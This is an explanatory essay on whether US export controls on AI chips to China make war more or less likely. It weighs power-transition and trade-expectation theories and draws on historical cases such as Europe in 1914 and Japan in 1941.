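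Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it would gain commercially from measures that hold them back, much as Nvidia would gain from selling to them. Its forecasts of when the contest will be decided have also moved later. A company paper from May 2026 described two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead, and in the other, China has nearly caught up and the race is eroding safety standards. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects that Amodei published a similar pair of scenarios in January 2025, with the decisive technology arriving in 2026 or 2027. If the decisive years keep being postponed, China has to expect the controls to be permanent.

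### Why equality might be more dangerous than a lead

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether states are safer when they are equal or unequal in power. Supporters of a balance of power think equality keeps the peace because no state can be confident of winning a war.

An opposing tradition, hegemonic stability theory, holds that international order depends on a single dominant state, or hegemon. It began as a theory about economics. In *The World in Depression* (1973), Charles Kindleberger blamed the depth and length of the 1930s slump on the lack of a country that would keep its markets open and lend during a panic. Britain was no longer able to do this, and the United States was unwilling. Robert Gilpin applied similar reasoning to war in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). In his account, a hegemon sets rules that suit it, and the rules hold as long as it has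 the power to back them. As other states gain power, the rules stop matching the balance of power, and in the past a great war has usually settled who would write the next set.

Power transition theory holds that war is most likely when a challenger that dislikes the existing order comes close to matching the dominant state's power. A. F. K. Organski proposed the theory in 1958 and tested it with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). Later researchers usually count the two states as equal when the challenger has between 80% and 120% of the dominant state's power.

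Fearon's model does not by itself explain why equality should matter, since the width of the bargaining range depends on the costs of war and not on who would win. Geoffrey Blainey's *The Causes of War* (1973) suggests that wars begin when governments disagree about their relative strength. Suppose, as before, that war costs each side 10 out of 100, and that A judges the odds correctly. If the two sides are equal, a deal becomes impossible once B puts its own chance of winning above 70%. If A has a 95% chance, a deal becomes impossible once B puts its own above 25%. In both cases B has to overestimate its chance by more than 20 points, but a government that is outclassed in nearly every weapon is less likely to make that mistake.

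The model in Robert Powell's *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) is less reassuring. The risk of war depends on whether the division of benefits matches the division of power, and equal power has no special importance. In the earlier case, A has a 60% chance of winning and holds 65 of the 100 at stake, which both sides prefer to war. If an AI breakthrough raises A's chance to 90%, A can expect 80 from a war and will no longer settle for 65. B can avoid a war by handing over at least 15. A sudden lead can therefore upset a peaceful arrangement, just as a rising challenger can.

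Power transition theory also supports two conflicting strategies. A dominant state can try to stop the challenger from catching up, or it can try to make the challenger content with the existing order. Denying China chips helps the first strategy but undermines the second, and selling them does the reverse.

### What the tests of parity found

Organski and Kugler examined pairs of leading powers between 1860 and 1975, over periods of about 20 years. Their 20 cases divide as follows:

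| Balance of power | Cases | Cases that led to war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, neither overtaking the other | 6 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, one overtaking the other | 10 | 5 |

If the five wars had fallen at random among the 20 cases, all five would have landed in the last row only about 1.6% of the time. But the cases are not independent, because each world war accounts for more than one of them. The table also gives less support to a policy of staying ahead than people often suppose, because pairs that were equal and stayed equal were as peaceful as pairs in which one side was far ahead. The danger may come from one side overtaking the other.

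Later work has complicated this. Woosang Kim, in studies published between 1989 and 1992, added the strength of each side's allies and found that rough equality made great-power war more likely, while one side overtaking the other mattered little. Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992), which covers all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965, found that war was less likely when one side was overwhelmingly stronger. These results more clearly support the view that a lead keeps the peace. But most of Bremer's pairs are not pairs of great powers, and a small country's reluctance to attack a much stronger one is weak evidence of how China would act.

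Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) identifies 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Critics object that this count depends heavily on which rivalries he included and how he described them. It cannot be read as a 75% chance of war between the United States and China.

Measuring power is hard too. Adjusted for local prices, China's economy overtook America's in the 2010s, so the dangerous moment may have passed without a war. At market exchange rates, China's economy is roughly two-thirds the size of America's, still below the 80% threshold. Power in AI is no easier to measure, because China is much closer to the United States in model quality than in computing power.

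Dissatisfaction is harder still to measure. The United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century without a war between them. Power transition theorists explain this by saying that the Americans were broadly satisfied with the British-led order. That may be right, but the theory risks becoming impossible to refute if scholars decide which challengers were satisfied only after seeing which ones fought.

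The most direct evidence about a world with one dominant power comes from the years since the Cold War. Great powers have not fought a large war against each other in that time, but Nuno Monteiro calculated in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended, mostly against much weaker states. A lead may deter other great powers while making its holder more willing to use force elsewhere. The lead also cannot fully explain the peace among great powers, because the United States and the Soviet Union avoided direct war when they were much closer to equal, and both periods had nuclear weapons.

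### Sharing AI with everyone except the rival

A country that wants to stay ahead of its rival can still sell AI to the rest of the world. The Biden administration tried to write this into law in January 2025, days before it left office, with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted the world into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
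|---|---|---|
| Close partners | 18, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Few limits |
| Most of the world | Among them India, Poland, Israel and Saudi Arabia | About 50,000 chips per country up to 2027, with exceptions |
| Countries under an American arms embargo | Among them China, Russia and Iran | Almost none |

Governments in the middle tier could double their chip limit by signing an agreement with Washington, and companies that met strict security requirements could buy more. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count toward the limit. An American cloud company with general permission to build abroad had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Most of the world would have been able to use AI, but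 the means to build the best models would have stayed with the United States and its friends.

The ceilings never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Poland, a NATO ally, was among those that had complained. That same week Trump visited the Gulf, where the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

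In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and the government supports those it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. With its rule, the Biden administration had treated foreign computing power mainly as a risk to contain. The new programme reflects the same worry as Huang's, that the rest of the world will build on Chinese rather than American technology.

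By late 2026, Washington was pursuing partnerships and sales instead of the three tiers. The Associated Press describes Pax Silica, an American-led initiative that began in 2025, as an effort to work more closely on AI supply chains with countries such as Japan, Britain and Australia. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan, and some observers saw it as a response. China also offers cheap open-weight models, which have won customers even among American companies. Washington now allows some sales of the H200 to China itself, which makes the distinction between customers and the rival less clear.

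People who want an American lead disagree about this policy. Amodei rejects the idea that the aim should be to "diffuse our technology stack around the world", because he thinks it treats AI as an ordinary export. He does want to spread AI's economic benefits within his coalition and to developing countries. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 against building large computing clusters in dictatorships that offered easy money. Amodei worries somewhat less about such places, because a government that seized a data centre could run advanced models on it but would not gain the ability to develop better ones.

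### Can a leader promise not to use its lead?

A lead that makes one side safer can make its rival less safe. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that democracies need enough AI to deter aggression, but asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, the kind of spiral that the Global Times article described.

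Beijing has reason to see an American lead as a threat. In January Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI to contain autocracies, and he supported helping intelligence services "disrupt and degrade" those regimes from the inside. Reuters' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* reports that Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and confrontation. An account linked to Chinese state media said serious talks could begin only after the United States showed that safety rules bound its own companies.

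Aschenbrenner's answer is for the United States to offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept limits on dangerous uses. He hopes the deal would also prevent a last-ditch attack. But China would have no guarantee during the years when the American lead was growing, and by the time the United States made its promise, nobody would be able to enforce it.

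Aschenbrenner cites the nuclear non-proliferation system as a precedent, since countries gave up the bomb in return for help with civilian nuclear power. But that bargain was mainly with countries that had no bomb. The Soviet Union, America's main rival, kept its arsenal and did not have to rely on American goodwill.

Supporters of a lead can also argue that democracies are less likely to abuse one, and can point to American restraint during the nuclear monopoly of 1945–49. China could also join the coalition Amodei proposes, but it would have to give up the AI-powered repression on which he believes the Communist Party relies. Beijing might well see the offer as a demand for a different government.

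The promise would be believable if the leader backed it with something it could not take back. Suppose again that A's chance of victory has risen to 90%, and that A promises to leave B with 35 of the 100. A would hold 65 but could expect 80 from a war, so B has no reason to trust it. Giving B access to A's models would not be enough, because A could cut it off. A would have to hand over enough chips, weights or know-how to bring its own chance of victory down to 75%. A could then expect 65 from a war, no more than it would get by keeping the promise.

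A may reasonably be afraid to do this. If AI helps to build better AI, technology meant to reduce A's advantage to 75% might let B catch up or pull ahead, and B cannot credibly promise to stop. A then faces the same problem that B faced before. Verification could help both by letting A transfer technology in stages and check what B did with it. But David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, told Fox News that the United States could neither trust China nor verify its compliance. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead and use it as leverage in negotiations, while developing the technology to check agreements between countries that distrust each other.

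How much the United States would give up by sharing also depends on how long it would otherwise stay ahead. China Books Review's *Before parity* assumes that China will catch up, and recommends "restrained advantage and conditional cooperation" in the meantime. If that assumption is right, the United States would be trading away a lead it was going to lose anyway, and would do better to bargain while it still had one.

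## The case that dependence on a rival is a danger

A government that hopes to use its chips as leverage needs its rival to keep depending on them. Realists, who explain world politics mainly by states' fears for their power and security, expect the rival to try to end that dependence, by force if necessary. They see interdependence as "just another word for vulnerability", according to the review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*.

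### Unequal dependence as a source of power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways in which trade makes a state more powerful. The first is the supply effect: imports can provide things the state needs for war. The second is the influence effect: the state can threaten to stop trading with any partner that would suffer from a break. According to Eichengreen, Hirschman founded the field now known as geoeconomics with his account of the influence effect.

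A country gains influence over a trading partner only if the partner depends on the trade more than it does. Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours to the south-east. In 1938 Germany bought 59% of Bulgaria's exports and supplied 52% of its imports, but Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's trade, so a break would have badly hurt Bulgaria and had little effect on Germany.

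When the United States sells AI chips to China, China gets the supply effect, since the chips make it stronger, and the United States gets the influence effect, since it can stop selling. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes how the economists David Yang and Ernest Liu tested Hirschman's predictions with modern data. They found that in trade generally, China has outsized power over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. China therefore has plenty to withhold in return.

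Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states try to control what they depend on or to depend on it less, which he thought helped to explain why great powers build empires. Within a country, a baker can safely leave the milling to somebody else because there are courts and police if the miller turns to blackmail, but states have no such protection.

We can't tell from his argument which of these a state will choose. A country that fears for its oil supply can conquer an oilfield or build nuclear power stations, and only the first means war. China was already trying to replace foreign technology before Washington restricted its access. The Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, aimed to make 70% of core components and materials domestically within ten years.

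Liberals, who hold that trade encourages peace, expect the more dependent state to be less likely to start a fight because it has more to lose, whereas realists expect it to be more aggressive because it wants to escape its dependence. Richard Rosecrance, a leading liberal, argued in *The Rise of the Trading State* (1986) that relying on foreign energy is much like relying on foreign fashions, and that losing either merely reduces a country's choices. This is hard to accept for oil, because factories need fuel more than a country needs imported clothes.

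### Watching and cutting off

Hirschman studied pairs of countries, but a state can also be vulnerable to a government it hardly trades with. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised Interdependence*, attribute this to the structure of economic networks. A bank wants to join the payment network that other banks already use, so one network becomes a hub connecting nearly all of them. Companies create such hubs for profit, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it against other countries.

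That government can watch what passes through the hub. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. The United States has done both with SWIFT, a service based in Belgium through which banks send each other payment instructions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and the European Union.

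A hub is of little use to a government that lacks the laws and agencies to exploit it. The United States spied extensively on internet traffic that passed through American companies, but Farrell and Newman point out that it had no comparable legal means of forcing those companies to cut other countries off. Some markets have no hub, such as oil, which has so many sellers that no single government controls the supply.

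Advanced chips are more like SWIFT than like oil. *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* (Wood, 2026) lists Taiwan's production of them as a chokepoint, along with China's processing of critical minerals. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers could both cut off foreign users and allow its government to spy on them. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities used to tolerate researchers who reached American models through foreign intermediaries, but have since told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that they say allow American surveillance.

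Farrell and Newman expect threatened states to withdraw from such networks, build their own or find hubs they can use in return. When Western governments considered cutting Russia off from SWIFT after it seized Crimea in 2014, the head of the Russian bank VTB went further, saying that doing so would put the countries "on the verge of war". In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, SWIFT disconnected seven Russian banks, including VTB. Russia did not attack any NATO country in response, so a state may endure even a severe cut-off when the alternative is a much larger war.

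### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

Liberals and realists both have trouble explaining when wars happen. Germany had traded heavily with its rivals for decades before 1914, and Japan depended on imports more in the peaceful 1920s than when it attacked the United States in 1941. Copeland (1996), in *Economic Interdependence and War*, argued that both schools had left out leaders' expectations about future trade. Dependence restrains a state whose leaders expect trade to continue, but pushes it towards war if they expect to be cut off.

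Copeland measures a country's dependence by adding what it gains from trade to what it would lose, compared with never having traded, if that trade were cut off. In his illustration, a country's economy is 100 without trade and 110 with it. Trade leads the country to specialise in some goods and import others, so if its partner later stops trading, its economy falls to 85. Liberals count only the gain of 10 and realists only the loss of 15. Copeland counts both, so the country's dependence is 25, the full fall from 110 to 85.

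The value of trade to a country depends on how likely its leaders think it is to continue. Suppose trade is worth 20 to a country if it continues, but the country would lose 30 if its partner cut it off after the economy had adapted. Both figures are relative to never having traded. If the country's leaders are 90% confident that trade will continue, the expected value of trade is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30 = +15. If they are only 30% confident, it is 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 30 = −15. Current trade may be exactly the same in both cases.

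A negative value doesn't by itself lead to war, because leaders also have to consider what fighting would bring. Suppose they put the value of war at −10. They would then put up with trade worth −5, but would rather fight than accept −15. For this country, the danger begins when confidence falls below 40%. The next table compares it with a country that is only a fifth as dependent:

| Confidence that trade will continue | Value of trade if dependence is high (gain 20, loss 30) | Value of trade if dependence is low (gain 4, loss 6) |
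|---|---|---|
| 90% | +15 | +3 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | −10 | −2 |
| 30% | −15 | −3 |

If both countries value war at −10, the less dependent one has no economic reason to fight, however pessimistic it becomes. The more dependent one has a stronger reason to keep the peace when it is optimistic, but also a stronger reason to fight when it is pessimistic.

Expectations of future trade can also keep the peace when countries trade little now. Copeland argues that the Soviet Union became more cooperative in the early 1970s and late 1980s partly because American leaders offered the prospect of much more trade. Likewise, the hope of buying American chips later could restrain China even if it buys few now.

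The theory describes a form of Fearon's commitment problem. A supplier may sincerely intend to keep selling, but it cannot bind its next government. If the dependent state expects a cut-off to leave it permanently weaker, it has a motive for preventive war. Its attempts to protect itself may also provoke the cut-off. For example, building a larger navy to guard its imports might frighten its supplier into restricting trade. Copeland calls this a trade-security spiral.

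### Objections to the theory

Copeland developed the theory in a 2015 book covering 40 periods of great-power crisis and war between 1790 and 1991. Reviewing the book in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016), Benjamin Fordham objected that every period in it contains or ends in a crisis or war. The book therefore omits quiet relationships, such as the one between Britain and the United States after 1896, and may underestimate how often trade keeps the peace.

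Fordham also thought that Copeland had improved the liberal argument more than he had refuted it. Liberals say that states avoid war because they would lose trade, and the trade they would lose is future trade. Gartzke similarly argues that it makes no difference whether two states are trading now or will start to if they stay at peace. Both critics have a point, but the usual liberal argument leaves out the alarming part of Copeland's theory, which is that dependence can make peace worth less than never having traded at all.

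Another reviewer, Patrick Shea, pointed out that an economy can adapt again after a cut-off and eventually return to 100. Copeland replied that by then its rivals might have reached 120 or 130, and that great powers care most about their relative position. For AI, the lasting harm from a cut-off depends on how fast the technology advances. A country that needed five years to replace foreign chips might never recover its position if the lead in AI were settled in those years, but would suffer much less if progress were slower.

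Shea's point also makes self-sufficiency look less dangerous than it does in Thompson's or Pham and Scholten's arguments. Suppose the country in the example learns to make most of what it imports, so that it would lose 10 instead of 30 in a cut-off. Even at 30% confidence, trade is then worth 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10 = −1, which is still better than a war worth −10. The country would be much less likely to fight out of desperation, although it would also have less to lose in a war it wanted for other reasons.

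In *When Trade Leads to War* (August 2022), Copeland applied the theory to Taiwan, which supplied more than 90% of China's high-tech chips. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited the island that month, China fired missiles and restricted trade in Taiwanese farm products but not in chips. Copeland took this as a sign that dependence was restraining Beijing. But he warned that if Chinese leaders came to expect Washington to cut off those chips, they might decide to take the island while they could. A prominent Chinese economist had already said that China should seize Taiwan's chip factories if the United States imposed sanctions like those on Russia.

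Copeland compared the chips with the oil that Japan needed in 1941. Japan could hope to capture oil, but Pham and Scholten's point about foreign suppliers implies that conquering Taiwan would not restore the supply of chips. Copeland himself noted that an attack might destroy the factories.

### What each side has learned to expect since 2018

Copeland advised the Biden administration to assure Beijing that it would keep getting Taiwanese chips, though not the Dutch machines used to make them. Beijing already had reasons to expect trouble when, about six weeks later, the administration banned the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China.

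Nobody outside the two governments knows exactly what their leaders expect. No survey measures it, and the records that might show it will probably stay secret for decades. But each government has repeatedly given the other reason to change its expectations.

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years because ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and stopped most of its business within weeks. Trump then intervened, and Washington lifted the ban in July after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine and replaced its board. Chinese leaders had seen that Washington could quickly shut down a major company, and that a president might spare it as part of a deal. Farrell and Newman think the episode led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers.

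The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019. A year later it stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei by extending the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made for the company with American technology. This time there was no deal. The Chinese government now had to expect that the United States could block a sale between a Chinese company and a Taiwanese one.

The controls of 7 October 2022 applied to the whole of China. They restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips, and barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories produce such chips. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States could no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead and needed "as large of a lead as possible". Chinese leaders could now expect the restrictions to last, however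 well individual companies behaved.

Chinese companies had reason to draw the same conclusion. In Stratechery's *Chips and China*, written that month, Thompson predicted that Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu would join Huawei as demanding customers for Chinese-made chips, the kind of customers that had helped TSMC improve. He expected China to take many years to replace the hundreds of foreign suppliers behind an advanced chip, but thought it had unlimited money and every reason to try.

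Nvidia responded to the controls by designing slightly weaker chips, the A800 and H800, that it could still sell to China. In October 2023 Washington tightened the rules to ban those as well, and in December 2024 it restricted the fast memory that AI chips need. Chinese buyers learned that a chip they could legally buy one year might be banned the next.

China has likewise exploited American dependence on its exports. In August 2023 it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it restricted exports of seven rare earths, and carmakers including Ford soon had to halt some production. That October it claimed control over foreign-made products containing even small amounts of certain Chinese rare earths, much as Washington had with Huawei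 chips that relied on American technology.

At the end of October 2025, Trump and Xi agreed a truce. China suspended its newest rare-earth rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Americans now had to expect that China could stop their factories too, and Beijing had evidence that using its leverage could win concessions.

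Washington was also reversing its policy on chips. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed for China, and in July it said it would allow them again. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much better H200 if the US government received 25% of the revenue, and licensing began in January 2026. Beijing might have concluded that it could buy access, or that access would last only as long as it suited Trump. The second conclusion may partly explain why it told companies to hold off on buying the chips.

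Access to models has also proved insecure. Lawfare reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. MacCarthy calls this power a "kill switch" and expects it to make other countries reluctant to give up Chinese models, since they could suddenly lose access to American ones.

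On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not their use through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology that is already public, and China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Many American companies run Chinese open-weight models. They can keep the models they have downloaded, but now have less reason to count on getting the next version.

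A month later, Washington closed a workaround to its chip controls that had let Chinese laboratories rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres instead of importing them. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes unnamed sources who say that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects a year or more between major releases if it loses this access entirely, twice the present gap. Chinese laboratories now have to expect Washington to close other workarounds too.

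### Can narrow controls preserve confidence?

Supporters of controls reply that restricting a few products need not make a rival fear for the rest of its trade. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), Sullivan described the Biden administration's policy as a "high fence around a small yard". The policy would deny China advanced technology with military uses and leave most other trade alone.

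Copeland's theory supports this reply as long as the controls stay narrow. Suppose the country for which trade is worth 20 if it continues and −30 if it is severed permanently loses a tenth of that trade, a loss of 3. If it remains 90% confident that the other nine-tenths will continue, those are worth 13.5, and the total is +10.5. It still has a strong interest in peace. But if the controls reduce its confidence in the rest to 50%, the rest is worth −4.5 and the total falls to −7.5. In that case, most of the damage comes from the country's lower confidence in future trade.

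One way to draw the boundary would be to sell China finished chips but withhold the machines for making them, as Copeland and Thompson recommend. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Matthew Pottinger (2023), deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, considers a similar "jet-engine strategy" of restricting tools and components so that China keeps relying on imported chips. He discusses that reliance as a means of deterrence. But Hirschman described such dependence as a source of power over a trading partner. Beijing would have good reason to suspect that Washington meant to use that power, and so might never feel confident enough for the arrangement to restrain it.

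Critics of the small yard can point out that its boundary has already moved many times. Biden's restrictions grew each year, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports early signs that the second Trump administration was expanding them further. Trump then relaxed some chip limits before tightening remote-access rules. Even the concessions may have done little to reassure Beijing, because a president can withdraw access within months of granting it.

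Because the controls are meant to keep the American lead as large as possible, Washington has to revise them whenever Chinese companies find a way to catch up. A fixed list of technologies would be enough if it only wanted to keep certain weapons out of Chinese hands. China therefore cannot secure its access by following the rules, since Washington may tighten them when Chinese companies succeed. Even narrow controls may also cover the technology that matters most. China could keep nine-tenths of its trade and still expect to decline if its leaders thought the missing tenth would decide which country was stronger.

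The truce of October 2025 suggests a different basis for confidence that trade will continue. Each country had shown that it could hurt the other, and both stepped back. If Beijing believes that its rare earths deter Washington from a complete cut-off, it does not have to trust American promises. But that confidence would last only as long as both countries keep their chokepoints, and each government is spending heavily to escape the other's. If the United States finds other sources of rare earths before China can make its own advanced chips, Beijing will again depend on American goodwill.

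## Five historical cases of trade between rivals

Liberals, realists and Copeland often cite the same historical episodes. Rival great powers that had traded heavily with each other went to war in Europe in 1914 and in the Pacific in 1941. Western Europe after 1945 and East Asia after 1979 were far more peaceful. Russia was sending most of its gas exports to Europe when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, although that war has not become one between great powers.

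### Europe in 1914

Before the First World War, foreign trade was equal to 38% of national output in Germany, 52% in Britain and 54% in France, according to figures cited by Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*. Their data for 1913 also show how unevenly the powers depended on each other:

| Trading partners | Share of the first country's trade | Share of the second country's trade |
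|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany | 10% | 12% |
| France and Germany | 12% | 7% |
| Germany and Russia | 14% | 45% |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 9% | 37% |
| Austria-Hungary and Russia | 4% | 3% |

Investment crossed the same borders. German money financed iron mines in Longwy-Briey, a French district that the German army would occupy during the war.

Germans disagreed about whether delaying war would help their country. In June 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II asked the Hamburg banker Max Warburg whether Germany should strike immediately or wait. Warburg told him to wait, saying that Germany grew stronger with every year of peace. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, wanted to fight before Russia finished rebuilding its army, which he expected to take another two or three years.

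On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. A month later Austria-Hungary, which Germany had promised to support, declared war on Serbia. Russia mobilised to defend Serbia, Germany declared war on Russia and France, and Britain joined when German troops entered Belgium. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 1969) describes the policy of the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, as a calculated risk. Bethmann Hollweg later asked himself repeatedly whether he could have avoided the war.

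Realists such as Waltz cite the outbreak of war in 1914 as evidence that trade does little to keep the peace. Some liberals reply that Germany was not democratic enough for trade to restrain it, or that leaders underestimated the damage a war would do. Gartzke and Lupu argue instead that trade did restrain the countries that traded heavily, and that the war began among those that traded little.

One study compares crises in two parts of Europe between 1871 and 1913. The powers that traded heavily still had many disputes. Britain and France nearly went to war over Siam in 1893 and over East Africa in 1898, and France and Germany clashed over Morocco in 1905 and 1911. They settled all these disputes without fighting. In the second Moroccan crisis, French lenders withdrew short-term loans from Berlin, German share prices fell, and German financiers pressed their government to ease the tension,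 which it did by backing down.

In the Balkans, where countries traded much less with each other, disputes led to wars in the 1870s, 1885, 1897, 1912 and 1913. In 1906, Austria-Hungary stopped importing Serbian livestock in a dispute known as the Pig War. Serbia found other buyers, so by 1914 neither country had much trade with the other to lose.

Alliances then linked the two parts of Europe. Germany and Russia had both held back in the Balkan crises of 1912 and 1913, and each now wanted to look firmer. Germany committed itself more tightly to Austria-Hungary, and Russia to Serbia. Gartzke and Lupu think trade made this more dangerous because both governments knew that a war would be ruinous for the other side too, so each expected the other to give way. In Gartzke's earlier work, trade helps governments show that they are serious, but in 1914 it may have made their threats harder to believe.

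Gartzke and Lupu's argument has some weaknesses. Russia belongs to both of their groups, and the war between great powers began when Germany declared war on Russia, although those two countries traded more with each other than any other pair in the data. The Balkans also differed from western Europe in more than trade, since the Ottoman Empire was collapsing there and new nations were fighting over its land. Gartzke and Lupu admit that they have not traced the effect of trade in leaders' deliberations. They rightly point out that a leader who avoids a fight for economic reasons may call it prudence, but this makes their claim harder to test.

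They also note that Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which all traded heavily, stayed neutral, while less integrated countries such as Bulgaria and Romania joined the war later. Britain fits this pattern less well. On 3 August the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told Parliament that Britain would suffer "but little more" by fighting than by standing aside, because a European war would stop its foreign trade anyway. In Fearon's model, a loss that a country will suffer whether or not it fights gives it no reason to stay out.

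Copeland reads 1914 as a case in which German leaders expected trade to get worse. German industry relied on imported ore, oil and food, and the country's leaders saw other powers closing off markets and raw materials. France favoured its own traders in its colonies, and British politicians were campaigning for tariffs that would favour the empire. Tariffs between Germany and Russia had been rising, and their trade treaty was due to expire in 1917. In September 1914 Bethmann Hollweg's government drew up a list of war aims that included the Briey ore field and a customs union in central Europe.

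Germany wrote that list after the fighting started, so it may show what leaders hoped to gain from the war more than why they began it. Gartzke and Lupu also object that Germany was a rising power and so had no decline to escape. It was rising relative to Britain and France, but Moltke was worried about Russia.

Finance could also add to such fears. Engelsberg Ideas' *Did globalisation cause the First World War?*, a review of a book by the historian William Mulligan, stresses that trade and financial links can cause tension as well as peace. French loans, for example, helped Russia build railways that would bring its troops to the German border faster, which was what Moltke feared.

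### Japan, 1931–41

In the late 1930s the United States supplied roughly 80% of Japan's oil, three-quarters of its scrap iron and most of its imported copper. Japan had few other suppliers.

Japanese leaders had already learned from the Depression to distrust foreign markets. The United States raised its tariffs in 1930, American demand for Japanese silk collapsed, and Britain began to favour trade within its empire. In September 1931 the Japanese army seized Manchuria, a region of north-eastern China with coal, iron and farmland, and in 1937 Japan invaded much of the rest of the country. Japan hoped an empire would make it self-sufficient, but the fighting increased its need for American oil and metal even further.

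The United States cut off Japan's supplies step by step. In July 1939 it gave notice that it would end its trade treaty with Japan. A year later it restricted aviation fuel and the best scrap iron. In September 1940, after Japanese troops entered northern Indochina, it banned exports of all iron and steel scrap to Japan, and it added copper that winter. When Japan moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze its assets. American officials then refused to release money for oil, which amounted to a complete embargo, and Britain and the Dutch East Indies also stopped selling.

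At the end of July, Admiral Nagano Osami, the chief of the naval staff, told Emperor Hirohito that Japan's oil would last two years, or eighteen months in a war. In November the prime minister, Tojo Hideki, warned that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing. Later that month the United States told Japan to withdraw from China and Indochina. In early December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the Philippines and British Malaya.

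By March 1942 Japan had captured the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. But American submarines sank so many tankers that by 1945 hardly any of the oil was reaching Japan.

Realists see Japan as a country that went to war because it depended on a rival. Liberals can reply that trade had already stopped, so it could no longer restrain Japan. In the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, Shea asks why Japan did not attack earlier if its leaders were acting on what they expected. Copeland replies that states try to restore trade before they use force. Japan held three rounds of talks in 1941 and turned decisively to war only in late November, when it was clear that Roosevelt would not lift the embargo.

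Copeland also has a controversial explanation for Roosevelt's refusal. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and Copeland argues that Japan would have used American oil to attack the Soviets from the east. In his account, Roosevelt needed the Soviets to survive, so he kept the embargo, knowing that Japan would probably strike south instead. Shea objects that war then seems likely with or without the oil. Copeland agrees that Japan was determined to attack somewhere, and says that his theory explains why it attacked the United States. That is a much narrower claim than saying the embargo made a peaceful country aggressive.

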